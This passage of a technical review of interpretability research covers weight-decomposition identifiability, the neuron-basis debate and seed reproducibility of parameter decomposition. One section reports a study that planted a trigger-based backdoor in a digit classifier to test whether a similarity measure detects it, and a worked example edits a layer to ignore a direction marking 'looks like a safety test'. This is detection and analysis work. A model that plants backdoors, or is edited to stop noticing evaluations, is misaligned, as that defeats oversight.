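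Removing the interference also didn't give Turner and colleagues a short description of their model. They estimate that preserving 90 per cent of the total help would take about 2.4 per cent of the virtual weights, or about 8 million numbers, nearly three times the model's parameter count. They suspect that tokens and features are the wrong units, and that the same model might need far fewer connections if described in terms of languages or parts of speech.

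## What the network's nonlinearity fixes

Between one weight matrix and the next, a network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. This gives every hidden layer a preferred set of axes, one per neuron, and with them a ready-made decomposition of the weights. Consider a layer that computes W_out ReLU(W_in x). If wᵢ is row i of W_in, dᵢ is column i of W_out and eᵢ is the axis of neuron i, then

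W_in = e₁w₁ᵀ + … + eₙwₙᵀ and W_out = d₁e₁ᵀ + … + dₙeₙᵀ.

Each neuron contributes one rank-one piece to each matrix, and the pieces sum exactly to the weights. Finding them requires no training. In the autumn of 2026, several researchers reopened the separate question of whether these pieces are also mechanisms.

### Rotating before and after ReLU

Without the ReLU, we could rotate the hidden layer and undo the rotation in the next matrix. With the ReLU, this works only if rotating before it has the same effect as rotating after it, and usually it doesn't. For example, rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives about (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying the ReLU first gives (1, 0), and rotating that gives about (0.71, 0.71).

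To see which linear changes ReLU allows, suppose that R is invertible and that ReLU(Rz) = S ReLU(z) for some matrix S and every z. If r is a row of R, the corresponding output on the left is ReLU(r·z), which bends where r·z = 0. The output on the right is a weighted sum of ReLU(z₁), ReLU(z₂) and so on, which can bend only where one of the coordinates is zero. So r must have exactly one nonzero entry. That entry must be positive, because ReLU(−z₁) is positive when z₁ is negative, but ReLU(z₁) is then zero. Since R is invertible, it can therefore only reorder the neurons and rescale them by positive numbers. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) uses these two operations to define when two sets of weights are equivalent.

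The ReLU only stops us from describing the hidden layer in rotated axes. It does not restrict how we split W_in into a sum, because the parts of W_in add up before the ReLU acts, so all the splits from the earlier sections remain available.

Which parameter changes leave a network's output unchanged depends partly on its nonlinear function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains that neurons can be reordered with any function, but can be continuously rescaled only if multiplying the function's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. ReLU has this property and tanh does not, but tanh allows sign flips because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

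A ReLU network can also have symmetries that go beyond single layers. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) shows that networks with different numbers of layers can compute the same function. For example,

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Both sides are 0 for negative x, rise to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stay at 1. The left side is a network with two hidden layers of one neuron each, and the right side has one hidden layer of two neurons. Reordering and rescaling neurons cannot turn one network into the other. So the function alone does not always determine the neurons, although a network's weights do.

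Most theorems in this area also assume that we know the network's output on every input, or at least throughout some region. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) gives a test that needs only a finite list of inputs. The test uses the products of the weights along each path from an input to an output. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change these products, because it divides one weight on the path and multiplies the next by the same number. For almost any set of weights, the outputs on the listed inputs depend linearly on the products as long as the weights change only slightly. The ranks of certain matrices can therefore show whether any nearby weights, other than rescaled copies, would give the same outputs. The test can't rule out that very different weights would also give them.

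### Attention heads

In a transformer's attention head, a value matrix W_V maps the vector at each position in the text to a vector with fewer coordinates. The head takes a weighted average of these smaller vectors, and an output matrix W_O maps the result back to the original number of coordinates. The averaging uses the same weights for every coordinate, so nothing between W_V and W_O singles out a particular set of axes. For any invertible matrix R, replacing W_V by RW_V and W_O by W_O R⁻¹ therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. If the smaller vectors have 64 coordinates, R has 4,096 adjustable entries, and the function can determine at most the product W_O W_V.

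The singular vectors of W_V alone depend on R, so only those of the product, which do not, can describe what the head does. Methods that judge parts by removing them are safer. If SPD splits W_V into subcomponents u vᵀ, applying R turns each into (Ru)vᵀ. This preserves the read directions and the effect of removing any combination of parts. Only the write directions change, so their individual coordinates should not be treated as meaningful.

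The query and key matrices, which determine how much one position attends to another, can be changed in a similar way without affecting the output, because attention scores depend only on the inner product of a query and a key. Many models also rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. In those models, R must commute with the rotations, which leaves much less choice.

### Networks that compute powers

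Some nonlinear functions fail to fix the neurons even in a single hidden layer. In a polynomial network, each neuron raises its input to a power p, so a network with one hidden layer and one output computes

b₁(w₁·x)ᵖ + … + bₙ(wₙ·x)ᵖ.

With p = 2, two neurons can compute x₁² + x₂² by squaring the two coordinates. But

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²,

so two neurons that square the sum and the difference compute the same function. This is the ambiguity of the matrix 2I again. A sum of squares equals xᵀMx, where M = b₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + bₙwₙwₙᵀ, and the function reveals only M.

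A higher power or a second output removes the ambiguity. With p = 3, the polynomial's coefficients form an array with three indices, b₁w₁⊗w₁⊗w₁ + …, and Kruskal's theorem can apply. With p = 2 and a second output such as x₁² + 2x₂², the outputs correspond to the matrices I and diag(1, 2), which serve as the two slices in Jennrich's algorithm. Only the squares of the coordinates, x₁² and x₂², can produce both outputs.

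Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, turn this into a general condition. The array for a network with several outputs has one index for the output and p indices for the input. Let k_in be the k-rank of the neurons' read vectors and k_out that of their write vectors. For n ≥ 2 neurons, k_in ≥ 2 and no write vector equal to zero, Kruskal's condition for p + 1 indices becomes

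p ≥ (2n − k_out) / (k_in − 1).

If the condition holds, the function determines the weights, up to reordering and rescaling the neurons. For two neurons and one output, k_out is 1 and k_in is 2, so the condition requires p ≥ 3. A second output can raise k_out to 2, and then p = 2 is enough. For almost all weights, the k-ranks are as large as the layer widths allow. A network with 10 inputs, 20 neurons and 10 outputs then needs p ≥ 30/9, so the smallest whole-number power that meets the condition is 4.

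There is a similar argument for ordinary networks. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, review methods that build tensors from a network's derivatives. If each neuron applies a smooth function σ, the matrix of second derivatives at the input x is

b₁σ″(w₁·x) w₁w₁ᵀ + … + bₙσ″(wₙ·x) wₙwₙᵀ.

Every neuron contributes the same rank-one matrix at every input, and only its weight changes, so the matrices at different inputs are slices of a tensor. When σ squares its input, σ″ is always 2, all the slices are equal, and the rotation ambiguity remains. When σ is tanh, the weights vary from input to input, and two inputs are enough for Jennrich's algorithm if the read vectors are linearly independent and the ratio of a neuron's weights at the two inputs is different for each neuron. A ReLU has no useful second derivative, but the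 network's slope changes by a multiple of wⱼ whenever the input crosses the place where neuron j bends, so the change gives the direction of wⱼ.

### Deep polynomial networks

With more layers, the result is weaker. Usevich and colleagues call an architecture finitely identifiable if, for almost all weights, only finitely many other weight settings compute the same function, not counting reordered and rescaled copies. They prove that a deep polynomial network without biases is finitely identifiable if every pair of successive layers would be finitely identifiable on its own. For this test, each pair is given as many inputs as the width of the narrowest layer up to that point, including the network's input.

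In the following cases the condition holds, provided that every layer before the output has at least two neurons:

- If the layers never get wider, squares are enough. With a single output, the last hidden layer needs at least third powers.
- If the layers shrink to a narrowest width b and then grow, squares are enough up to the narrowest layer. A later hidden layer of width d needs a power p with d/p ≤ b − 1. With b = 10 and squares, such a layer can have up to 18 neurons.
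- For any other widths, a power of at least 2d − 1 in each hidden layer of width d is enough.

If a layer of 10 neurons feeds a layer that squares, the second layer cannot be identifiable if it has more than 55 neurons, because a quadratic form in 10 variables has only 55 coefficients. Biases change the bounds slightly, but squaring is still enough for identifiability if no layer is wider than the one before it.

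Usevich and colleagues conjecture that the weights are in fact unique for almost all settings. It can't be true for all of them, as their own counterexample shows. Consider a network with the two outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². It could square the two coordinates, add and subtract the results, and square again. It could also square x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ first. Half the sum of these squares is x₁² + x₂², and half their difference is 2x₁x₂. Squaring both and subtracting gives

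(x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)² = (x₁² − x₂²)².

Every two-layer block in both networks has unique weights, but one network starts from the coordinates and the other from their sum and difference. An analyst who read off the neurons would correctly describe a different algorithm for each network.

Usevich and colleagues prove that if a network can compute a function, then a network with one more neuron in any hidden layer can compute it in infinitely many different ways. The uniqueness theorems therefore cover only networks without redundant neurons. Even then, they hold only for almost all weights, not every choice, and training may well tend to produce the exceptions.

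For ordinary activation functions, the proofs are different. Usevich and colleagues credit Fefferman with the first uniqueness theorem for deep networks, which applies to tanh activations. They also cite a theorem for ReLU networks in which no layer is wider than the one before it, and say it holds for almost all weights. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes the same result more cautiously, as holding for a region of weights with nonzero volume.

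### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is a more practical kind of polynomial network. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the input, multiplies them, and writes the product along a direction d, so its output is (a·x)(b·x)d. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) points out that the layer's weights form a three-index tensor and that the neurons are a CP decomposition of it.

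It would be a mistake to apply Kruskal's theorem to that tensor and conclude that the layer's function determines its neurons. Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, the function depends only on a symmetrised version of the tensor, in which each pair of entries that multiply the same two inputs has been replaced by its average. One neuron that multiplies x₁ by x₂ has the same effect as two neurons that square, because

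x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

Each output of the layer equals xᵀMx, where M is that output's symmetrised matrix. The eigenvectors of M give a standard way to write the output as a weighted sum of squares. In 2025 Michael Pearce and four co-authors applied this to bilinear layers trained on toy tasks, images and language. They found that a few eigenvectors often accounted for most of an output and were interpretable. Working from the weights alone, they used these eigenvectors to detect overfitting and to construct inputs that fooled an image classifier.

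However, the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen perpendicular to one another, and must be if the eigenvalues differ. The layer's neurons need not be. Suppose that two neurons compute x₁² and (x₁ + x₂)², and that the output is their sum. The eigenvectors instead give approximately

2.62(0.85x₁ + 0.53x₂)² + 0.38(0.53x₁ − 0.85x₂)².

Neither term matches a neuron. The method forces the directions to be perpendicular, as a singular value decomposition does. This affects the strongest eigenvector less than the later ones, which have to be perpendicular to it whatever the layer computes. Decomposing the matrices for several outputs together could avoid this constraint, because those matrices are slices of one tensor.

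### Comparing networks without choosing parts

For some purposes we don't need parts at all. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose a measure called tensor similarity, which compares the functions of two networks. For networks f and g, it is

E[f(x)·g(x)] / √(E[f(x)·f(x)] · E[g(x)·g(x)]),

where E is the average over inputs with independent Gaussian coordinates. In networks built only from additions and multiplications, this average follows from the weights, so no one has to run the networks on any data. The calculation proceeds layer by layer and never builds the full tensor, which would be enormous for a deep network. The similarity is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other.

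If the two networks that compute x₁² + x₂² both have output weights of 1, the read vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one network, and (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) in the other. The cosine similarity between the two weight matrices is zero, but the networks' tensor similarity is 1 because they compute the same function. The tensor similarity between x₁² and x₂² is 1/3. It is above zero because neither output is ever negative.

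Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear network to recognise photographed digits and then gave it a backdoor, so that it labelled any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The backdoor worked 96 per cent of the time, while accuracy on normal test images stayed at 81 per cent. They then measured how sharply each kind of similarity distinguished copies of the network saved before they added the backdoor from copies saved afterwards.

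| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last measure shows the change most clearly, but using it requires knowing the trigger in advance. Tensor similarity revealed the change without that knowledge, and comparing outputs one at a time could locate it. But tensor similarity gives random noise the same weight as any other input, so it can count differences between networks that never matter on real images. It also doesn't work for standard transformers, because their nonlinear functions are not polynomials. It doesn't divide networks into parts, so it can show that two networks differ without showing which mechanism changed. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues list identifying that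 mechanism as future work.

### The case for neurons

Interpretability researchers had mostly stopped treating neurons as units because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation for this was superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay published by Goodfire, Cammarata argues that this explanation was mostly wrong. He had helped produce some of the original evidence, including a much-cited neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. After he retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of them were.

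A "neuron pole" is one sign of a neuron's output, positive or negative. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

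In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more systematic tests on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers also traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

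Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they examined. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, replacing the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

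A neuron can seem simpler when judged by its output than by what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and the other about a password cracker called John the Ripper. They switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

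Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reports that selected neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. These neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders.

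The sparsity figure from Tigges and colleagues looks less impressive in other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The 7.8 per cent that Tigges and colleagues kept in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also excludes one expert that runs on every token, which they left intact. Counting that expert raises the share to about 18 per cent. An explanation that lists 286,000 neurons for one token is long, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

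### Whether a neuron is a mechanism

A network's neurons are unique in a way that subcomponents found by training are not. In current language models such as Qwen3, each neuron computes SiLU(g·x)(u·x), where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplies the result by a write vector d. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the network's function, and neither does multiplying u by a nonzero number and dividing d by the same number. Mixing two neurons generally does change the function, so the neuron axes are fixed.

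But this uniqueness comes from the architecture, so it also holds for a network with random weights, which has learned no mechanisms. The toy network for compressed computation is a less extreme example. We can identify all 50 of its neurons perfectly and still not have a separate part for any of its 100 functions. SPD recovered a separate input part for each function by using directions that combine neurons.

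The number of neurons also depends on the network's width. Cammarata trained versions of his image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small network may have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has several neurons for specific kinds. He takes this as evidence that networks group related things sensibly. It also means neurons raise the same problem as feature splitting in sparse autoencoders, except that the network's designer, rather than the analyst, chooses the number of parts.

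Interpretability is better evidence than uniqueness that neurons are mechanisms, but whether a neuron counts as interpretable depends on the test. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes several tests, including whether a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, has a short description, plays one causal role or resists splitting into smaller components. A unit can pass one test and fail another. The "John" neuron, for example, passes if we judge it by its output but fails if we judge it by its inputs. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, the principal components of the activations explain the network more completely than its neurons do and are easier to interpret. Turner and colleagues, who studied interference weights, still describe neurons as polysemantic, with each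 activation contributing to several features depending on the context.

The removal test in the neuron experiments is also weaker than VPD's. Tigges and colleagues set all the weak activations to zero together, so weak activations that cancel one another would pass their test but could fail VPD's. Neurons exist only in the MLPs, so even with a perfect account of them, the attention heads and their rotation ambiguity would require another method.

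VPD's results offer some support for both sides. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, notes that VPD found fewer live subcomponents in the MLPs of its language model than those MLPs have neurons. This is one of her reasons to think that superposition occurs in the vectors passed between layers but not in the neurons. If VPD is right, the MLPs did not need to implement more mechanisms than they had neurons. But with fewer subcomponents than neurons, the two can't correspond one to one, so either some subcomponents involve several neurons or some neurons do almost nothing.

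## Whether repeated runs find the same components

If the criteria single out one set of parts and training finds it, decomposing the same network twice should give the same parts both times. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by running VPD five times on their four-layer language model, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the subcomponents and the other random choices in training. They compared the runs using MMCS, which here is the average similarity between each part in one run and the closest part in another.

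| Parts compared | MMCS between trained runs | MMCS with untrained parts |
|---|---|---|
| Write vectors | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Read vectors | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Clustered components | 0.32 | not reported |

### Reading the scores

The untrained scores are above zero because each vector is matched to the most similar of many candidates. A random direction in 768 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.12 to the nearest of 1,000 other random directions. The chance level for whole subcomponents is much lower because both vectors have to match. The similarity between two rank-one matrices u vᵀ is the product of their write-vector and read-vector similarities, so two subcomponents that score 0.7 on each vector score only 0.49 as a whole. A score of 0.28 is therefore far above chance, but also far below the score of 1 that identical subcomponents would get.

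An average of 0.28 could come from a few excellent matches or many mediocre ones. If 27 per cent of subcomponents had exact counterparts and the rest were unrelated, whole subcomponents would average 0.28, but write vectors would average only about 0.36. The actual average for write vectors is 0.48, which means that many subcomponents must have a partial counterpart, or one that shares only one of their two vectors. A histogram of the best similarities would be more informative than the average.

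MMCS can also be low when two runs differ only in ways that may not matter. Splitting the matrix 2I along the axes or along the diagonals gives parts with the same sum, but the two splits score 0.71 when single vectors are compared and 0.5 when whole parts are compared. The score falls as the block gets larger. If two runs find the same block of perpendicular directions but rotate it at random, their vectors score about 0.6 for 10 directions and about 0.36 for 50. MMCS can also overstate agreement because several parts can share one partner, so adding parts to the second run can raise the score but never lower it.

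### The same test on transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also ran five seeds of several kinds of transcoder. A transcoder imitates an MLP, the part of a layer that contains the neurons, by mapping its input to its output with only a few units active at a time. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, while each unit of a cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers. When trained to reproduce each layer's activations, the usual method, the per-layer version scored 0.81 and the cross-layer version 0.61. When trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, they scored 0.44 and 0.35.

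Repeated runs of VPD agree slightly more than repeated runs of transcoders trained on the final output, and much less than those of transcoders trained on the usual layer-by-layer target. The per-layer transcoder's score fell by almost half when its target changed to the final output, which suggests that training on the final output causes much of the disagreement. It isn't clear that a layer-by-layer target would help VPD as much, because VPD already reproduces the hidden activations with an error of 0.41, compared with 0.33 when Bushnaq and colleagues added a loss for them. Repeating the seed test with that loss would show whether it improves agreement.

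Other evidence also suggests that the final output is a weak training signal. Cao and colleagues applied VPD to one matrix of the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B, then asked a language model to pick out the one text in five that didn't belong with a given subcomponent. The language model succeeded 20 per cent of the time, which is chance. It succeeded 62 per cent of the time with parts found by their own method, which trains them to reproduce the matrix's own output. Adding the same target to VPD made its subcomponents easier to interpret, though not as easy as theirs. This comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, but it fits the transcoder results.

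### Changing the number of subcomponents

Repeating a decomposition with more subcomponents available also tests whether the method suffers from feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues compared two VPD runs, with half and four times the main run's capacity. They counted two parts as a match if their write vectors had a similarity above 0.5. In the smaller run, 2.7 per cent of the subcomponents had more than one match in the larger run. The figure was 57.0 per cent for per-layer transcoders that also grew eightfold, from about 4,000 to 32,000 units.

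These two figures probably exaggerate the difference. Across VPD runs of equal size, the average best similarity between write vectors is only 0.48. Many subcomponents may therefore have no match above 0.5, and those can't have two. Bushnaq and colleagues report similar results for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Counting only the subcomponents with at least one match would be fairer.

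The other test of splitting is more convincing. Across four VPD runs covering the same eightfold range, the number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and neither sparsity nor accuracy changed much. The number of live transcoder units, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the number available. So with fixed penalties, the number of live subcomponents VPD finds is much more reproducible than the subcomponents themselves.

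### Why runs might disagree

Low agreement between runs does not prove that the criteria have several solutions, because the search may get stuck in different local minima. *Unsupervised EHR-based Phenotyping via Matrix and Tensor Decompositions* (2022), a review of methods for finding patterns in patient records, recommends guarding against this by starting from many random points and interpreting either the run with the lowest loss or the most consistent one.

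Acar, Papalexakis and colleagues (2014) ran into both problems in *Structure-revealing data fusion*, using simulated data with known parts. They decomposed a three-index array together with a matrix that shared some of its parts. In one case, two of the true parts occurred only in the matrix. Runs that reached the same loss found the same plane for these two parts but different directions within it, as we would expect from the rotation ambiguity.

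In another case, the method could identify the true parts only with a sparsity penalty, and the penalty's strength affected how often the search succeeded. About 50 to 75 per cent of random starts found the true solution with a weak penalty, but only a few in 1,000 did with a strong one. VPD's importance penalty could involve the same trade-off, and Bushnaq and colleagues list the penalty among the settings that need the most tuning.

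For VPD, rotation within blocks of subcomponents that the network always uses together is probably not the main cause of the disagreement between runs. If it were, adding up the subcomponents in each block should bring the similarity close to 1, but clustering raised it only from 0.28 to 0.32. This test is weak, because Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune the clustering carefully and two runs may group corresponding subcomponents differently.

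Vigouroux and Sharkey got much better agreement on a smaller problem. They decomposed only the weights that the same language model needs to complete "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Two seeds gave very similar read vectors. The write vectors were also similar, but somewhat less so in the query and key matrices. They also decomposed the model for each prompt separately, and 69 of the 77 subcomponents from the joint decomposition had a strong match in at least one of these runs.

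One explanation for the good agreement is that the smaller problem is easier to optimise. On a toy network, the method converged in about 500 steps, compared with 2,500 for a full decomposition. But the parts are also coarser. On these two prompts, the full decomposition of the language model uses 1,708 subcomponents, about 22 for each of the 77 parts in the smaller one. With so little variety in the data, parts that would otherwise be separate can merge, and their sum is easier to determine than the individual parts. We therefore can't tell from the good agreement whether better training would make full decompositions agree.

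Vigouroux and Sharkey also describe a cause they call drift. The query and key vectors in a decomposition may both rotate away from the originals and still produce the right attention scores. Removing parts at random or in the most damaging way should prevent this, because the altered queries must then work with the original keys, and vice versa. They suspect some drift remains, since the write vectors in the query and key matrices are consistently the least reproducible.

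### Measurements that would separate the causes

The scores that Bushnaq and colleagues published can't distinguish between these explanations. The following tests are new proposals for parameter decomposition, though several borrow from work on tensors and other models. They would give different results depending on the cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Final losses | Loss partway between the two sets | Agreement after better training |
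|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation within a block | Equal | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Separate, equally good optima | Equal | Higher | Unchanged |
| Poor optimisation | Usually unequal | Varies | Higher |

Comparing final losses is the easiest test, since the runs already exist. *Revealing subject-specific temporal patterns from longitudinal data* applies a similar rule, discarding one six-part model because no two runs reached similar losses. For VPD, one should compare each term of the loss separately. The main run finished with a total loss of 24.62, but about 24.0 came from the penalty on the remainder, the part of the weights that the subcomponents leave out. The errors from removing parts and the penalties on importance and frequency together added only about 0.6. Two runs could therefore have almost the same total but differ a lot in the terms that determine which parts are mechanisms.

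The next test is to measure the loss along a path between two solutions. If two groups of independent parts have the same size and the same sum, some matrix R converts one into the other, and applying R gradually gives such a path. If the groups differ only by a harmless rotation, the loss stays constant. Between two of the ten equally good splits of the hidden identity matrix in the five-feature network, the loss would rise and then fall, because the intermediate splits need more parts per input.

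To find groups worth comparing, one can check whether they span the same subspace. *A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), which concerns models of brain activity, compares seeds with the measure

O = 2‖QᵀQ′‖² / (L + L′).

Here the columns of Q and Q′ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, L and L′ are the numbers of columns, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The measure doesn't depend on sign, order or rotation, so the two splits of 2I score 1.

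Comparing groups of subcomponents from two runs by the overlap of their subspaces works only for small groups, because two random subspaces of dimension L in a space of dimension d have an average overlap of L/d. VPD has about 415 live subcomponents per matrix, so comparing all of them at once in 768 dimensions could give an overlap of about 0.54 by chance. Even a perfect overlap doesn't show that two groups do the same thing. For example, the matrices 2I and diag(3, 1) read from and write to the same plane but transform it differently. The sums of the two groups have to match as well.

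If the losses differ, the next step is to train for longer, or to start new runs from the best solution with some noise added. If poor optimisation caused the disagreement, agreement should then rise. In an online reply, Bushnaq and colleagues discuss one case where optimisation may matter, that of circuits that are active on nearly every token. They say that separating two such circuits would lower the loss unless the network always uses them together, but that they don't know whether the current method would separate them.

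### Agreement without correctness

High agreement between runs would not prove that the parts are right. Splitting the weights into neurons, or by singular value decomposition, gives practically the same parts every time, whether or not those parts are mechanisms. Per-layer transcoders score 0.81 for agreement between seeds, yet more than half of their units have several matches in a larger transcoder. Runs of one size can therefore find the same units even when a transcoder of another size would split them.

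Selecting features that recur can also make runs agree more. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several sparse autoencoders, kept those most likely to reappear in other runs, and used them to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief training, the new autoencoder was more repeatable than an ordinary one and reconstructed the activations nearly as well. This is useful, but the selection would also keep features that reappear because of a bias in the method.

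The five VPD runs differ only in their seed. They use the same data, penalties and importance predictor design, so any bias these introduce affects all five runs. A stronger test would also vary those choices and check which components still appear.

### A space of faithful decompositions

According to Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, meeting VPD's criteria gives confidence that the parts found are "real, computational structure". But in the paper itself, Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all mechanistically faithful, rather than one correct set. They would like runs to agree, other things being equal, but they think faithfulness is probably closer to the right goal for a decomposition.

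They argue that neural networks are highly degenerate: many different solutions work equally well, which is part of why training succeeds. But this mainly concerns different weights that produce similar behaviour, and all five VPD runs decomposed the same fixed weights. The existence of many equally good networks doesn't imply that any one of them has many faithful decompositions. The subcomponents and the importance predictor are also trained, so they could be degenerate too, but that needs separate evidence.

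The theory for exact decompositions gives only limited support to the idea that runs differ because many decompositions are equally good. In a single linear layer with varied enough data, requiring exact removal and sparse use can leave only one decomposition. The known exceptions include blocks, ties such as the ten splits of the hidden identity matrix, and redundant mechanisms. A range of decompositions wide enough to explain a score of 0.28 would probably have to come from the errors that VPD tolerates. Those errors are not small, since a long enough search finds removals that make the main run perform worse than random guessing. Nobody has shown that the five runs are optimal or equally faithful, so poor optimisation is at least as likely an explanation.

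Another new proposal is to test Bushnaq and colleagues' reading by combining removals from different runs. In a single linear layer, a part that is truly unneeded on some input adds nothing to the output. Subtracting the unneeded parts of both runs from the original weights would therefore leave the output on that input unchanged, even if the parts overlap. If this also held approximately for the language model, the runs would agree about what is unneeded on each input despite dividing the weights differently, as Bushnaq and colleagues' reading predicts. If removing both runs' parts together changed the output much more than removing either run's parts alone, the likely causes would be errors in the importances or redundant mechanisms, with each run discarding the copy that the other kept.

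## What interpretability claims can rest on

Only some components recur across repeated runs of VPD, but many useful claims about a network don't require every component to be unique. Consider a block of subcomponents that the network always uses together. As before, let U hold its write directions and V its read directions, so the block equals UVᵀ. Any other split into the same number of parts has the form (UR)(R⁻¹Vᵀ) for some invertible matrix R. A claim about the block survives rotation if it stays true for every R.

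### Sorting claims by what rotation changes

The sum UVᵀ is the same for every R, so anything computed from it is too, such as its rank, its output on a given input and the effect of removing the whole block. The subspaces the block reads from and writes to also stay the same, because the columns of UR span the same subspace as the columns of U. The individual columns change with R, and so do the labels an analyst would give them and the effect of deleting one part.

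For any nonzero vector in the read subspace, some split contains a part that reads along it. So whatever concept an analyst has in mind, some split has a part for it, as long as the concept's direction lies in that subspace.

How much uniqueness matters depends on the task. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that a linear classifier works equally well after any invertible linear change of coordinates. Steering a model towards a concept may require only the right subspace, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual element.

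For example, suppose a layer computes 2I on inputs spread across the plane, and an input's component along c = (0.6, 0.8) measures how much a text looks like a safety test. One decomposition run splits the matrix into a part that acts on the component along c and a part that acts on the component along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). The analyst reports a mechanism that recognises safety tests. A second run splits the matrix along the coordinate axes, and neither part has a clear label. Both runs support the claim that information about safety tests passes through this layer, but neither shows that the network processes it separately from everything else.

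Neither of the second analyst's parts reads along c, but that doesn't show that the network has no mechanism for safety tests. In a block of rank 50, a direction in the read subspace can have a cosine similarity of only 1/√50, or about 0.14, to every part, so a search for close matches would miss it. A better test is to check the whole block's output for an input along c. If the output is zero, no part of any split responds to c. But another block, or weights that the decomposition leaves out, might still process the same information. Seeing no change after removing a block doesn't prove absence either, because a duplicate elsewhere may do the same job. Claiming that a mechanism is absent therefore takes much more evidence than claiming that one is present.

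Suppose someone wants to edit the weights so that the layer ignores c. With the coordinate split, the obvious choice is to delete 2e₂e₂ᵀ, the part closest to c. This changes the output on c from (1.2, 1.6) to (1.2, 0), which still has 60 per cent of the original length. It also changes the output on the unrelated input (0.8, −0.6) from (1.6, −1.2) to (1.6, 0). Subtracting 2ccᵀ instead gives zero on c and leaves the output on the unrelated input unchanged. For any block W and any c of length one, the matrix to subtract is (Wc)cᵀ, which doesn't depend on the split. But the direction c must come from data about safety tests, because the decomposition doesn't identify it.

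The editor can also report how much subtracting this matrix changed certain outputs, regardless of how the parameters are split into mechanisms. But the claim that the matrix was the network's own mechanism for safety tests depends on that split.

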